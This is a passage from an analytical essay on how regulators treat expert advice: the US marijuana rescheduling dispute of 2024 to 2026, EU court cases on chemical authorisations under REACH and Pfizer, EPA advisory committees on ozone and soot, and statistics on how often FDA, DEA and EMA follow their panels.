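Garland signed the proposal to move marijuana to Schedule III himself, and the government published it on 21 May 2024. Kreit notes that DEA had not signed on and that, according to the proposal's text, it had not yet reached a view on the right schedule. Mikos (2024), in *Marijuana and the Tyrannies of Scheduling*, writes that DEA accepted HHS's analysis "under prodding", but the proposal did not go that far. DEA scheduled a hearing, but it stalled while the agency's Administrator considered an appeal on a preliminary matter.

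In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Attorney General to finish the rulemaking as quickly as the law allowed. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., standing beside him, called the evidence "anecdotal" because researchers had been unable to do scientific studies. MMJ International Holdings' *Kennedy's Own Words Raise Questions About DOJ's Marijuana Rescheduling Order* (2026) quotes the remark from the official transcript. MMJ has an interest in the quotation, since it is developing cannabis-based medicines and is suing over what the government did next. Still, the remark complicates any theory of binding findings, because the Act gives the Secretary the power to bind DEA, and Kennedy seemed less confident in the evidence than his department had been in its 2023 evaluation.

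In April 2026 the Acting Attorney General, Todd Blanche, set a new hearing on the 2024 proposal, which covers all marijuana. At the same time, he issued a final order that immediately moved FDA-approved products containing marijuana and marijuana covered by a state medical licence to Schedule III. For this order he used the treaty route, which requires neither an HHS evaluation nor a hearing.

The government already had a favourable evaluation from HHS but chose a route that gave the evaluation no legal force. Lawton's 1972 opinion would have blocked that choice, because she had also concluded that the Single Convention required marijuana to be in Schedule I or II, the only schedules with the production quotas the Convention demands. The Office of Legal Counsel revised this conclusion in 2024. It again called the question close, but thought DEA could use Schedule III and fill a "modest gap"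 in the controls by regulation.

Opponents have challenged the order in the D.C. Circuit. In late November, a coalition of them argued that the process was unlawful and asked the court to reverse the order (Reisman 2026, *Anti-Pot Coalition Says DOJ's Rescheduling Is Fatally Flawed*). The 2024 opinion that made Schedule III possible may also make the order vulnerable. If the Convention allows Schedules I, II and III, it does not require any one of them, which makes it harder to justify skipping the ordinary procedure.

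State-licensed marijuana businesses have brought a different complaint in the same court, saying that DEA changed the terms of the order through guidance on 30 October without public comment or stated reasons. MMJ International Holdings' *Marijuana Rescheduling* (2026) emphasizes the businesses' admission that they could not immediately meet some of the federal obligations, because the government had justified the order by citing the treaty.

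### The hearing on the test

The hearing on all marijuana ran from 29 June to 15 July 2026 before Derek Julius, DEA's chief administrative law judge. DEA, which had defended Schedule I for half a century, argued for Schedule III. It admitted seven parties, all opponents of the change, including three states and the campaign group Smart Approaches to Marijuana.

The opponents' main complaint was that HHS had changed the test partway through. In the transcript that DEA (2026) published, the agency's lawyer tried to rule out this argument at the start. He told the judge that the hearing could not address whether the two-part test was lawful, because the Office of Legal Counsel had settled that question and its opinion bound both DEA and the tribunal. His first witness was Dominic Chiapperino, the FDA official who had overseen the evaluation. Chiapperino described ten months of work by a team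 of about 14 specialists, whose groups reviewed laboratory studies, patterns of use, harms and medical use.

Under cross-examination he agreed that marijuana would have failed the five-part test. Lange reports in *Prohibitionists Punch Back at Cannabis Rescheduling Hearing* that Kevin Sabet, who runs Smart Approaches to Marijuana, said the question was whether the government could "change the rules in the middle of the game" to reach a result it wanted. One opponent's lawyer asked the judge to throw out the proposal, but Julius replied that he could only recommend what to do with it.

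Sabet's complaint has some force. HHS reached opposite recommendations in 2015 and 2023, and it introduced the new test after a president who had promised to decriminalise marijuana asked for a review. But the old test was hardly neutral, since more medical experience could not have made a plant's chemistry reproducible. The legal argument for the new test also rests on the word "accepted", which has been in the Act since 1970. HHS would have had a stronger case if it had published the test and invited comments before collecting evidence.

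The witnesses disagreed more about the standard than about the facts. Bertha Madras, a Harvard professor who testified for Smart Approaches to Marijuana, accepted that studies had found benefits for some conditions, according to DEA's brief, but thought the evidence too weak to pass the FDA's process for new medicines. DEA replied that this was the wrong standard. Luli Akinfiresoye, a DEA pharmacologist, testified for the opponents that marijuana has no accepted medical use under the five-part test. Hasse (2026), in *Marijuana Rescheduling*, counted 25 references to her in the opponents' final brief and one in DEA's.

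Applying "significant deference" in its brief, DEA also argued that the opponents could defeat HHS's findings only with contrary evidence strong enough to rebut them. Marks and others had worried about regulators discarding the experts' science, but here the regulator agreed with the experts, and deference protected both from challenges by others. That protection matters more as the evidence ages. One opponent's lawyer pointed out that a national survey in the evaluation stopped at 2019, before 16 more states had opened shops for recreational marijuana. Chiapperino answered that 2023 was fairly recent and that such gaps were sometimes part of rulemaking.

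DEA rarely cross-examined the opponents' witnesses, and Mondaq's *The Quietest Fight Of DEA's Life* (2026) warned that the judge might settle on Schedule II. He could do so while accepting all of HHS's findings about medical use, since Schedule II also requires an accepted medical use.

### The audit report

The parties filed what were meant to be their last briefs on 17 August. In a report on drug scheduling published on 23 September, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the FDA had no written procedures for its evaluations and recommended that the agency set out criteria for judging a drug's potential for abuse relative to other substances. Three of the opponents asked Julius to admit the report as evidence, and he paused the case the next day.

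National Law Review's *Marijuana Rescheduling Temporarily Paused* (2026) notes that the auditors did not examine whether marijuana belonged in Schedule III or find fault with the evaluation of the drug. They also found that DEA's recent final decisions had matched HHS's recommendations. Their criticism still points to a weakness in the Office of Legal Counsel's approach. Deferring to a finding makes sense if the evaluators applied a known standard, but the FDA had never written down how it judged relative abuse, which was half of the case for Schedule III.

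On 22 October Julius refused to reopen the hearing for new testimony but allowed further briefs (Angell, 2026, *DEA Judge Denies Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents' Request To Reopen Hearing*). In the final briefs, filed in early November, DEA repeated that the report did not undermine the proposal, while the opponents argued that the procedural failings had done lasting damage (Angell, 2026, *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing*). By early December Julius had not issued a recommended decision. Once he does, the parties can file objections and DEA's Administrator will decide. A court case will probably follow.

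### After *Loper Bright*

That court will apply a different rule from the one used in 1994. For forty years, federal judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, which was called *Chevron* deference. The Supreme Court ended it in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, five weeks after Garland's proposal appeared. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, although they still defer to agencies on facts that substantial evidence supports.

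Kreit argues that this change, together with the split between HHS and DEA, will probably force DEA to give up its five-part test for good. DEA won in 1994 because the court found its reading of the statute reasonable, and a reasonable reading is no longer enough. He adds that HHS's findings on harm could help campaigners press for a schedule lower than III.

The change could also hurt HHS, because its two-part test is also an interpretation of the statute. Neither HHS's medical expertise nor the Justice Department's opinion requires a court to accept that test. The Supreme Court did not overturn earlier decisions that relied on *Chevron*, so DEA's opponents can still cite the 1994 ruling, although that ruling allowed DEA to use the five-part test and did not require it. The line between finding and interpretation now affects both what HHS can impose on DEA and how closely judges will check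 the result. Both agencies therefore have a reason to describe their reasoning as science wherever they can.

### What the statute left out

Congress could have avoided much of this dispute with a few more sentences. Almost any question about a drug touches on "scientific and medical matters." A drafter who wants findings to bind would do better to list the questions that the evaluation body must answer, such as the rate of overdose deaths or the size of a drug's effect on pain, and then state who decides whether the answers meet the legal test. If the test has a threshold, the statute should set it, or require someone to set it in public before the evaluation starts.

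The statute should also specify the stage at which the findings stop binding the regulator. If they bind only until the regulator proposes a rule, they control whether a case begins and have much less influence on how it ends. If they bind to the end, the people affected need another place to challenge the science, such as a hearing before the evaluation body. The law would still need a way to account for new data, such as a date after which the evaluators must update their findings. HHS sent its evaluation of marijuana to DEA in August 2023, and more than three years later DEA was still relying on it.

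## What a regulator must show to depart from advice: chemical regulation

Regulators of chemicals and air pollution in Europe and the United States may usually reject their scientific advisers' opinions, but they often have to defend the rejection in court. An American financial regulator that refuses its stability council's recommendation is unlikely to have to do so. The more justification judges demand, the closer formally advisory opinions come to binding the regulator. Judges have also struck down decisions by regulators who accepted advice without checking it.

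### Rejecting a scientific opinion

The leading European case, *Pfizer Animal Health v Council*, concerned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers fed to pigs and poultry in low doses to speed their growth. Doctors did not use virginiamycin itself, but they used or hoped to use related drugs, which might stop working if resistance spread from bacteria in livestock to bacteria that infect people. Denmark banned virginiamycin in animal feed, and the European Commission asked its scientific committee on animal nutrition whether the evidence justified the ban.

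In July 1998 the committee answered that it did not, because it had found no new evidence that resistance from animals would compromise human medicine. The Commission proposed an EU-wide ban anyway. A committee of national representatives failed to reach a decision, so the proposal went to the Council, where ministers from the member states vote. That December the Council banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics in feed. Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, sued.

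The EU's Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, upheld the ban on antibiotic additives in 2002. According to the court's press release, reprinted in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), an authority must consult the competent scientific committee even if no statute requires it, unless it can secure an equivalent scientific basis. The committee's advice does not bind the authority, but an authority that departs from it must carefully and impartially examine everything relevant to the case, including the committee's reasoning.

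The most demanding part of the judgment, quoted in *Taking Reasoning Seriously* (Paskalev, 2012), requires an authority that disregards a scientific opinion to give reasons "of a scientific level at least commensurate with that of the opinion". Citing public concern does not meet this standard. The Council met it partly because other expert bodies, including the World Health Organization, had recommended in 1997 and 1998 that the practice end.

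The court still refused to let the scientists decide, because they had "neither democratic legitimacy nor political responsibilities". Paskalev explains that an authority can reach a different conclusion from the same studies because a careful scientist waits for strong evidence before reporting an effect, while a minister has to decide whether to wait for that evidence as the risk continues. The precautionary principle allows the authority to act before anyone has proved harm, if the risk is real and not just conjecture. The court therefore accepted that ministers could give weak evidence more weight when the possible harm was severe.

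Scholars disagree about how much the judgment restrains regulators. Joseph Corkin thought it required so little that EU institutions could protect most decisions from legal challenge, while Damian Chalmers and Elizabeth Fisher thought the burden too heavy. Paskalev reconciles these views by arguing that an authority can choose from a wide range of decisions but must justify its choice with high-quality reasoning. He shares the worry that having to justify a departure deterred the institutions, and wrote that they effectively never departed from their advisers' advice again. If so, non-binding advice may have much the same effect as binding advice.

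### Authorisation under REACH

Three cases after *Pfizer* showed that European regulators face legal risks when they follow their scientists' advice, as well as when they depart from it. The cases arose under the EU's chemicals laws, chiefly REACH, a 2006 regulation that can require companies to seek permission to use the most dangerous substances.

The case concerned two lead-based pigments, one yellow and one red, which manufacturers put in paint for bridges, cranes and road markings because the colours are bright and last well. The pigments can cause cancer and harm reproduction. In 2012 the Commission added them to the REACH list of substances that need authorisation, with a "sunset date" of 21 May 2015. After that date nobody could sell or use them without authorisation, unless an application made at least 18 months earlier was still pending. DCC Maastricht, a Dutch supplier, applied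 in November 2013, just before the deadline, for six uses of each pigment.

An applicant must submit an analysis of possible substitutes. The European Chemicals Agency then asks outsiders for information on alternatives, and two of its committees evaluate the application. The Committee for Risk Assessment examines the danger and how well the applicant controls it. The Committee for Socio-economic Analysis examines the benefits of continued use, the costs of refusing it and the alternatives. Under the regulation, they have ten months to produce draft opinions, and the applicant may comment on the drafts before the opinions become final.

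The Commission then drafts a decision and submits it to the REACH Committee, which consists of member state representatives. The Commission can adopt the decision if a qualified majority supports it, based on both the number of states and their populations. The Commission must take the two scientific committees' opinions "into account", so they are advisory.

The Commission can grant an authorisation on two grounds. If the applicant adequately controls the risk, the Commission must grant it. Otherwise, the Commission may grant it only if the social and economic benefits outweigh the risk and there is no suitable alternative. The second ground mixes findings with value judgements. Tests can show how quickly a lead-free paint fades, but someone has to decide how much fading to accept in order to avoid lead.

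The Commission used the second ground for DCC Maastricht's pigments because it thought the company had not adequately controlled the risk. The socio-economic committee had supported the application. In the REACH Committee, however, two member states and Norway reported that nobody on their territory used lead pigments in yellow road markings, and one of them had banned the practice twenty years earlier. Twenty-three states voted for the authorisation, three voted against and two abstained. The Commission granted it in September 2016, and Sweden, which had voted against it, sued.

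### Accepting advice without checking it

The General Court annulled the authorisation in 2019, and the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the annulment in *Commission v Sweden* (2021). The applicant must show that no suitable alternative exists, and the Commission must verify this. The Commission may disregard negligible uncertainties, but only after examining enough reliable information in detail. In this case, it authorised the pigments while still unsure whether suitable alternatives existed.

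The authorisation allowed the pigments only where no other substance could achieve the necessary performance, which merely repeated the legal test. It also required the companies using the pigments to report by June 2017 on whether alternatives were available, so the Commission was still collecting evidence on the main legal question after deciding it.

The Commission argued that it had made a legitimate policy choice by treating an alternative as suitable only if it performed as well as lead. The Court replied that such a rule would be unlawful, because REACH aims to replace dangerous substances and refusing any loss of performance would often prevent that. The Commission can decide how much loss is tolerable, but it cannot rule out all loss as a matter of principle.

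The Court criticised the Commission's examination but not its dependence on the committees. Still, the ruling makes it hard for the Commission to defend a decision just by citing them, because it has a duty to check even when an opinion is favourable or a large majority of states is in favour.

The next case involved chromium trioxide, a carcinogen used in chrome plating and to protect aircraft parts from corrosion. In 2020 the Commission authorised several broad categories of use for a large group of companies, although its expert committees had noted gaps in the data on workers' exposure and could not rule out that alternatives existed for some of the many products involved. The European Parliament challenged the authorisation. In April 2023 the Court of Justice annulled most of it in *Parliament v Commission*, because the Commission had relied on the committees' overall conclusions without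 resolving the doubts they had raised.

According to the European Commission's *European Court of Justice Judgment in Case C-144/21* (2025), applicants must now describe each use precisely enough to allow a meaningful search for alternatives. They must also justify the level of performance they need, provide exposure data that represent all the sites covered, and give solid evidence for any claim that customers would reject a substitute. The Commission found that twelve pending applications fell short, mostly because the applicants had not justified the performance they required, and told them to send more information for the socio-economic committee to assess.

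These rulings also changed what the advisers have to do. ClientEarth, an environmental law group, complained in *Lead Chromate case and SEAC* (2021) that the socio-economic committee still did not systematically identify and weigh uncertainties. In one application, the committee had accepted a plan for replacing a chemical although it was unclear whether the company would ever find a substitute that worked. Setting out its doubts can make a committee's advice more useful in court, but it also makes it harder for the Commission to grant the application.

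Successful court challenges to REACH authorisations did not immediately protect people from these chemicals, because annulment returns the applicant to the position it was in while its application was pending, when it could keep selling. In the pigments case, annulment would have removed the annual limits of 2,100 tonnes of the yellow pigment and 900 tonnes of the red. The Court of Justice therefore kept the unlawful authorisation in force until the Commission made a new decision. In the chromium trioxide case, it kept the authorisation in force for only one year. When that year ended in April 2024 without a new decision, the companies could continue to use the substance without having to meet the authorisation's safety conditions.

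### An error inside the committee

In the third case, the committee itself made the mistake. Titanium dioxide is a white pigment found in paint, medicines and toys. In 2016 a French health agency proposed that the EU classify it as a presumed human carcinogen when inhaled. The Committee for Risk Assessment recommended the weaker category of "suspected" carcinogen in 2017, and the Commission adopted that classification in 2019 for powders containing at least 1 per cent of very fine particles. Manufacturers and users challenged the classification.

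The committee had relied heavily on a study in which rats developed lung tumours after breathing titanium dioxide dust. Enough of almost any insoluble dust will overload a rat's lungs, and tumours that arise in this way are poor evidence that the substance itself causes cancer. To judge whether the lungs had been overloaded, the committee needed to know how much space the dust took up in them, which depends on its density. It used the density of individual particles, but the particles clump together with gaps between them, so the same weight of dust fills more space and overloads the lungs sooner.

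The General Court annulled the classification of titanium dioxide in 2022. According to Chambers' *Titanium dioxide*, the court held that the committee had made a manifest error in its treatment of density, which made the study an unreliable basis for the classification. The Commission made the same error by adopting the committee's opinion.

France and the Commission appealed. In its judgment of 1 August 2025, the Court of Justice held that the General Court had gone too far by deciding for itself which density was appropriate, since that requires a scientific assessment (Court of Justice of the European Union, press release, *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification*, 2025). But judges could ask whether the committee had considered every relevant factor. The committee had not, so the Court upheld the annulment of the classification.

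The distinction lets judges review science without claiming to be scientists, but it can be slight in practice. To recognise that clumping was relevant, the judges had to understand how it affected the calculation, which brought them close to saying which figure was wrong. Bailleux, who analysed the judgment, sees such distinctions as a sign of reluctance to carry out a genuine review for manifest error.

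The case is a problem for defenders of binding findings because the evaluation body made the error. But it is also hard to expect the regulator to catch such errors. In *Pfizer* the court said that a public authority needs enough technical knowledge of its own to understand the full significance of its experts' analysis. Few regulators have the expertise to recalculate the dust load in a rat's lungs, and those that did would have less need for an expert committee.

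### Science panels at the EPA

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has several outside panels whose legal status differs. For pesticides, Congress created a seven-member Scientific Advisory Panel. The EPA Administrator selects its members from nominees of the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation. The EPA must seek the panel's comments when it proposes pesticide regulations or moves to cancel a pesticide's registration. It must then publish those comments with its response, as it must for comments from the Secretary of Agriculture.

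The Science Advisory Committee on Chemicals, which Congress added to the toxic substances law in 2016, has a weaker position. Under the statute it advises "at the request of the Administrator". The EPA regularly asks it to review draft chemical assessments, but the statute does not require the agency to follow its advice or explain why it has not.

The Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee has more influence. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to set national limits for common air pollutants that protect public health with "an adequate margin of safety", and to review them every five years. The committee reviews the science and recommends changes. If the EPA's proposal or final rule differs from the committee's recommendations in any important respect, the agency must explain why. Anyone harmed by the rule can ask the D.C. Circuit to review the explanation.

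In 2006 the committee recommended an annual limit for fine particles, or soot, of 13 to 14 micrograms per cubic metre of air, but the EPA kept the existing limit of 15. The committee asked the EPA to reconsider, and then publicly questioned whether the Administrator had given "full consideration" to its advice, according to Legal Planet's *The importance of outside advisors and career staff* (2009).

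In *American Farm Bureau Federation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2009), the D.C. Circuit sent the annual health limit for fine particles back to the EPA. The agency had not adequately explained why 15 micrograms per cubic meter was low enough, given the risks of short-term exposure and the evidence that long-term exposure causes illness. The court also rejected the separate limit meant to prevent haze. The EPA had made it identical to the health limit after comparing the health limit with one of the few less protective options in the committee's range, although about two-thirds of the options would have been substantially more protective. The EPA lowered the annual health limit to 12 in December 2012.

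### Was the advice science or policy?

Four years later the committee lost a similar argument over ozone, the main ingredient of smog. All 23 members of its ozone panel had recommended lowering the limit from 80 parts per billion to between 60 and 70. In 2008 the EPA chose 75. States and environmental groups argued that the EPA had not properly explained why it departed from the advice.

The D.C. Circuit set out two ways for the EPA to reject the committee's advice in *State of Mississippi v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2013). If the EPA disagrees with the committee's science, it must give a sound scientific reason, and judges will check whether substantial evidence supports it. Or it can accept the science and explain the policy considerations that led it to a different limit, which judges will review much more lightly. An agency cannot just say that the evidence is uncertain, because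 whether evidence is uncertain is itself a scientific question.

The EPA nearly lost the case on that last point, because it had referred only in general terms to declining certainty below 75. The court wrote that this would have been unacceptable if the committee had concluded that harm was likely at 70. But the committee had never made clear whether it expected harm at 70 or only considered that level prudent. The judges assumed it was a judgment about prudence, and they deferred to the EPA on that question.

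There were also real scientific doubts. The best laboratory evidence on ozone below 80 parts per billion came from experiments in which thirty volunteers breathed it at 60 parts per billion, and at most six lost 10 per cent or more of their lung function. One of the committee's advisers called the amount of data "pitiful", and the researcher who ran the experiments warned against drawing strong conclusions from them.

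The EPA lost in court over its separate ozone limit for protecting crops and wild plants. It agreed with its advisory committee that exposure over a whole growing season mattered most for plants, but kept an eight-hour limit identical to the one for human health. It justified this by comparing that limit with a cumulative seasonal level of 21 ppm-hours, although the committee had recommended no more than 15. The court sent the limit back because the EPA had never stated what level of protection plants needed.

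American and European judges both expect a regulator to give scientific reasons for departing from scientific advice. The D.C. Circuit added that the agency must respond to its advisers' findings only if the advisers separate them from their recommendations. The Regulatory Review's *Agencies May Differ from their Expert Scientific Panels* reads the ruling as giving the EPA's policy judgement priority whenever the agency explains it rationally. However, Congress had asked the committee to recommend limits, and a limit with a margin of safety can't be purely scientific. The same problem arose over "accepted medical use" in the marijuana dispute.

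### Policy presented as science

Wendy Wagner, an American law professor, argued in "The Science Charade in Toxic Risk Regulation" (1995) that agencies exaggerate how much of a decision rests on science. Experiments can show that a chemical causes tumours in rats at high doses, but they cannot measure a one-in-a-million risk at the low doses people encounter, because that would take millions of animals. Agencies therefore rely on assumptions about how risk falls with dose. Choosing a cautious assumption is a policy decision, yet the agency may present the resulting limit as a scientific finding.

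Wagner blamed this partly on the courts. Judges tend to defer to technical judgements, so an agency that describes its choice as science is safer from challenge, and its political leaders escape blame for an unpopular limit. As a result, the public cannot see the value judgement well enough to argue with it, and agencies spend years on studies that could never settle the question. She proposed changing the incentives so that agencies would do better in court if they separated the science from the policy.

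*Mississippi* goes some way towards that, since the EPA won by calling its choice of 75 a policy judgement. But the ruling also gave the advisers a reason to disguise their preferences. *The Bush Ozone Standards and the D.C. Circuit*, a comment on the case, predicted that the committee would use the phrase "in our scientific judgment" and discuss the probability of harm instead of whether a risk was acceptable.

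In the next ozone review, the committee did separate its scientific advice from its policy advice. In 2014 it advised that the science supported a limit anywhere from 60 to 70. As policy advice, it added that the EPA should choose a figure below 70 because 70 offered little margin of safety. The EPA chose 70 in 2015, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the choice in *Murray Energy v. EPA* (2019). The agency was free to reject the recommendation to go below 70 because it was a policy judgment.

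*Pfizer* gives regulators a stronger incentive to present a lower tolerance for risk as a scientific disagreement. The European court let the authority decide how much risk society should accept, but a minister who wants to ban a product that scientists consider safe still needs reasons of a scientific standard. A ministry therefore has reason to collect supporting studies before imposing a ban.

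### Should agencies have to follow the majority?

Adrian Vermeule, a law professor at Harvard, proposed a much stricter rule than either court adopted. In "The Parliament of the Experts" (2009), he argued that an expert panel's vote is usually more likely to be right about facts, causes and predictions than an agency head's own view. He concluded that an agency should have to follow a panel's majority, or at least a large majority, unless it has what he called a second-order reason for doubting the panel, such as bias among its members. The agency head's own reading of the studies would not qualify.

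The case for counting votes draws on a theorem by the eighteenth-century French mathematician Condorcet. If a question has two possible answers and each expert independently has a 60 per cent chance of choosing the right one, the majority on a panel of seven will be right about 71 per cent of the time, and the majority on a panel of 23 about 84 per cent. An agency head deciding alone would have to be considerably better informed than any single member to do as well.

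The calculation assumes that the experts' errors are independent, which is doubtful for panels whose members, like Britain's drug advisers, tend to share professions and sources of evidence. If all 23 rely on one experiment and adopt the same mistaken assumption, their agreement is little stronger evidence than one opinion. The density error in the titanium dioxide case was such a mistake, and adding members would not have helped if they had all accepted the same figure. The theorem also implies that if each expert is more likely to be wrong than right, a larger panel makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

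Vermeule's proposal covers only facts, causes and predictions, so a panel has to separate these from its policy views before anyone can count the votes. In the ozone case, the EPA objected that the panel's recommendation mixed science with policy, which gave it a second-order reason to depart from the advice. In the virginiamycin case, the Council also relied on the views of other expert bodies, which may count as a second-order reason if those bodies were better placed to judge. But *Pfizer* also allowed ministers to prevail merely because they weighed the same studies differently, which Vermeule would not have allowed.

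Paskalev in effect replies to proposals like this one. He thinks elected or politically responsible authorities must engage with the evidence themselves, because how much evidence is enough depends on what is at stake. Vermeule later became more sceptical of strict judicial review. In "Thin Rationality Review" (2016), he and Jacob Gersen argued that courts should, and mostly do, ask only whether an agency acted on some rational ground. Judges who took that approach would be unlikely to enforce a duty to follow the majority.

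### Replacing the advisers

Rules that require a regulator to answer a panel are also weaker if the regulator can easily replace the panel's members. The EPA Administrator appoints the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee. On 28 January 2025, about a week into President Trump's second term, the EPA's acting head dismissed all of its members, along with those of the Science Advisory Board, the agency's general science panel. The Biden administration had also dismissed all the members of both panels in 2021. The 2025 dismissals did not include the toxic-substances committee, which that August reviewed draft assessments of several phthalates, chemicals that make plastic flexible.

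The Clean Air Act still requires the EPA to consult a committee and explain any departure from its advice. But the duty to explain, like the British promise to explain rejected drug advice, gives officials a reason to appoint advisers who will agree with them. If the new advisers recommend a weaker limit, an agency that wanted to keep the stricter one would have to explain why.

The EPA has also sought to abandon a limit without a new review. In 2024 it lowered the annual soot limit from 12 to 9, within the range of 8 to 10 that most of the committee had recommended. In November 2025 it stopped defending that limit in court and asked the D.C. Circuit to strike it down, arguing that the previous administration had not reviewed the evidence thoroughly enough. To weaken the limit by rulemaking, the agency would have had to seek the committee's advice and publish its reasons for rejecting it,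 but it could ask the court to strike the limit down without doing either.

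## How often advice is followed, and what the rates show

A follow rate covers only the questions that a regulator put to its experts and then decided. It leaves out the EPA's attempt to drop its soot limit through the courts, because that route required no expert advice. The rate also depends on what the person counting treats as a match between advice and decision.

### Eighty-four scheduling decisions

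The fullest recent count for American drug scheduling is in *Drug Scheduling*, the Government Accountability Office's audit of 23 September 2026. According to High Times' *DEA Judge Freezes Cannabis Rescheduling Over a Report About Missing Paperwork* (2026), the auditors examined 208 substances on which DEA took scheduling action from 2020 to 2025. The law required an HHS evaluation for 95 of them, and DEA considered one each time. By the end of 2025, DEA had made final decisions on 84 of the 95, all matching HHS's recommendations. The other 11 were still under extended temporary orders.

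DEA followed HHS's advice in 84 out of 84 cases, but this does not prove that it always does. If it departed from the advice in 3.5 per cent of cases, it would still follow it 84 times in a row about one time in twenty. The rate also leaves out 113 substances, more than half the total, because DEA can control drugs by routes that need no HHS evaluation, such as emergency orders.

Counting how often final rules match HHS's advice leaves out disagreements that end in a veto, which is HHS's strongest power. When HHS uses its veto, as it did on kratom in 2018, there is no final rule to compare with the advice.

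The auditors found that the FDA lacked written procedures and that DEA had none for weighing HHS's recommendations. They worried that the process depended on who held the jobs. DEA and HHS therefore reached 84 matching decisions largely through habit and working relationships, which new officials could change.

### Votes of the FDA's outside panels

The FDA is free to reject the advice of its panels of outside experts. Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, studied 376 meetings from 2008 to 2015 at which a panel voted. Of these, 271 concerned first approvals, 78 new uses and 27 safety measures, according to RAPS's *When FDA and advisory committees disagree*. The FDA's action matched the vote 78 per cent of the time. The two differed more often when the panel was divided and when the question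 was about safety. In three-quarters of the disagreements, the FDA was stricter than its panel.

A later study of prescription drugs suggests the opposite. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, compared 298 votes from 2010 to 2021 with what the FDA had done by November 2022, and found agreement in 88 per cent. The FDA had approved 142 of the 147 new drugs that a panel supported (97 per cent), but had withheld approval from only 40 of the 60 that a panel opposed (67 per cent).

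Much of the gap between how often the FDA follows positive and negative votes is due to time. One year after the vote, the FDA had approved 85 per cent of the drugs that panels supported and had withheld approval from 88 per cent of those they opposed. Companies then had years to gather more evidence. Among the drugs that the FDA eventually approved, the median wait was 74 days after a positive vote and 700 days after a negative one. An approval two years later may rest on a trial that the panel never saw, so it does not necessarily mean that the FDA overruled the panel. Panels voted a second time on only eight new drugs, and six of those votes changed from no to yes.

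The cut-off date also determines whether the FDA or its panels look more cautious. At one year, they disagreed on 30 new drugs, and in 22 of those cases the FDA had not approved a drug that the panel supported. Zhang and colleagues, who also stopped counting after a year, found a similar share, three-quarters. By November 2022 there were 25 disagreements, and in 20 of them the FDA had approved a drug that the panel opposed.

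The way tied votes are counted also affects the rate. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* counted three ties as disagreements and found that the FDA followed 75 of 88 panels, or 85 per cent. Without the ties, the rate would be 88 per cent.

| Decisions | Period | Cases | What counts as agreement | Follow rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEA scheduling, from the 2026 audit | 2020–2025 | 84 | Final rule matches HHS's recommendation | 100% |
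| FDA, Zhang and colleagues | 2008–2015 | 376 | FDA action within a year matches the vote | 78% |
| FDA, Daval and colleagues | 2010–2021 | 298 | FDA action by November 2022 matches the vote | 88% |
| FDA, *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members* | 2017–2021 | 88 | FDA action within a year matches the vote; ties count against | 85% |

Daval and colleagues offer three explanations for the high agreement: the panels persuade the FDA, they predict what it would have done anyway, or the FDA organises the meetings to get the answer it wants. The study of temporary members partly tests the last one. About half the voters at these meetings were temporary members, whom the FDA adds for a particular session. If it chose them for their opinions, they should agree with it more than the permanent members do. Their agreement rate was higher, at 87.5 per cent compared with 80.7 per cent, but a gap of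 that size could easily be due to chance.

### Fewer panels

The FDA was already consulting its panels less often before 2025. Daval and colleagues counted 50 drug meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. An earlier study they cite found that panels reviewed more than half of new drugs before approval in 2010 and 6 per cent in 2021.

The decline then became much steeper. The FDA held 14 advisory meetings of all kinds in 2025, down from 38 the year before, and meetings about drugs fell by 72 per cent (Lawrence 2026, *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings*). FDA leaders called the panels slow and expensive. George Tidmarsh, who ran the FDA's drug centre for part of 2025, thought panels should advise on general questions, such as which outcomes a trial for a muscle disease should measure, instead of voting on each drug (KFF Health News, *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon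 Expert Reviews of New Drugs*). Drug panels resumed in April 2026 after a nine-month gap. Advisers voted 6 to 3 against one AstraZeneca cancer drug and 7 to 1 for a new use of another (McKenzie, *First FDA ODAC meeting without Pazdur highlights conceptual challenges with trial*).

The FDA also rejected a larger share of the advice it received. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies counted seven votes in 2025 and found that the FDA went against three of them, compared with 16 per cent of votes from 2020 to 2024 (BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*). It approved two drugs that panels had opposed and rejected one that a panel had supported. Seven votes are too few to show that the FDA's attitude changed. At the old rate of 16 per cent, three or more disagreements in seven would happen about 9 per cent of the time. The FDA would also probably disagree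 with panels more often if it convened them only for its hardest cases.

If a regulator stops consulting its panels, its decisions no longer count toward the follow rate. Losing the panel meetings is probably worse for the public than a few more rejected votes, since the meetings also let outsiders hear the company and the agency argue about the data. Lawrence also reported, citing three agency officials, that the White House must now approve new panel members. If so, a future rise in the follow rate could reflect changes in panel membership.

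### European medicines

In the European Union, a committee of national experts at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) evaluates most new medicines, and the European Commission makes the decision. The committee's opinion is advisory, but the Commission must explain any draft decision that departs from it, and such departures are very rare. Gehring and Krapohl, two political scientists, argue that this procedure strictly limits what the non-scientific participants can do for reasons of their own.

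One of them concerned Translarna, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease. The EU gave it a conditional licence in 2014 and required its maker, PTC Therapeutics, to do more research. In September 2023 the EMA's committee advised against renewing the licence, and it confirmed that advice in January 2024. The Commission declined to adopt the opinion and sent it back in May, asking the committee to consider patient registries and other data from ordinary treatment. BioPharma Dive called this a rare decision against the agency's advice. The committee reviewed the drug again and still concluded that its effectiveness had not been confirmed (EMA, *Translarna*). In March 2025 the Commission decided not to renew the licence (Duchenne UK, *European Commission decides not to renew the market authorisation of Translarna*).

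A comparison of final decisions with final opinions would count Translarna as agreement, even though the Commission kept the drug on sale for more than a year after the experts confirmed their advice. That delay mattered to the families who wanted the drug and to the health services that paid for it.

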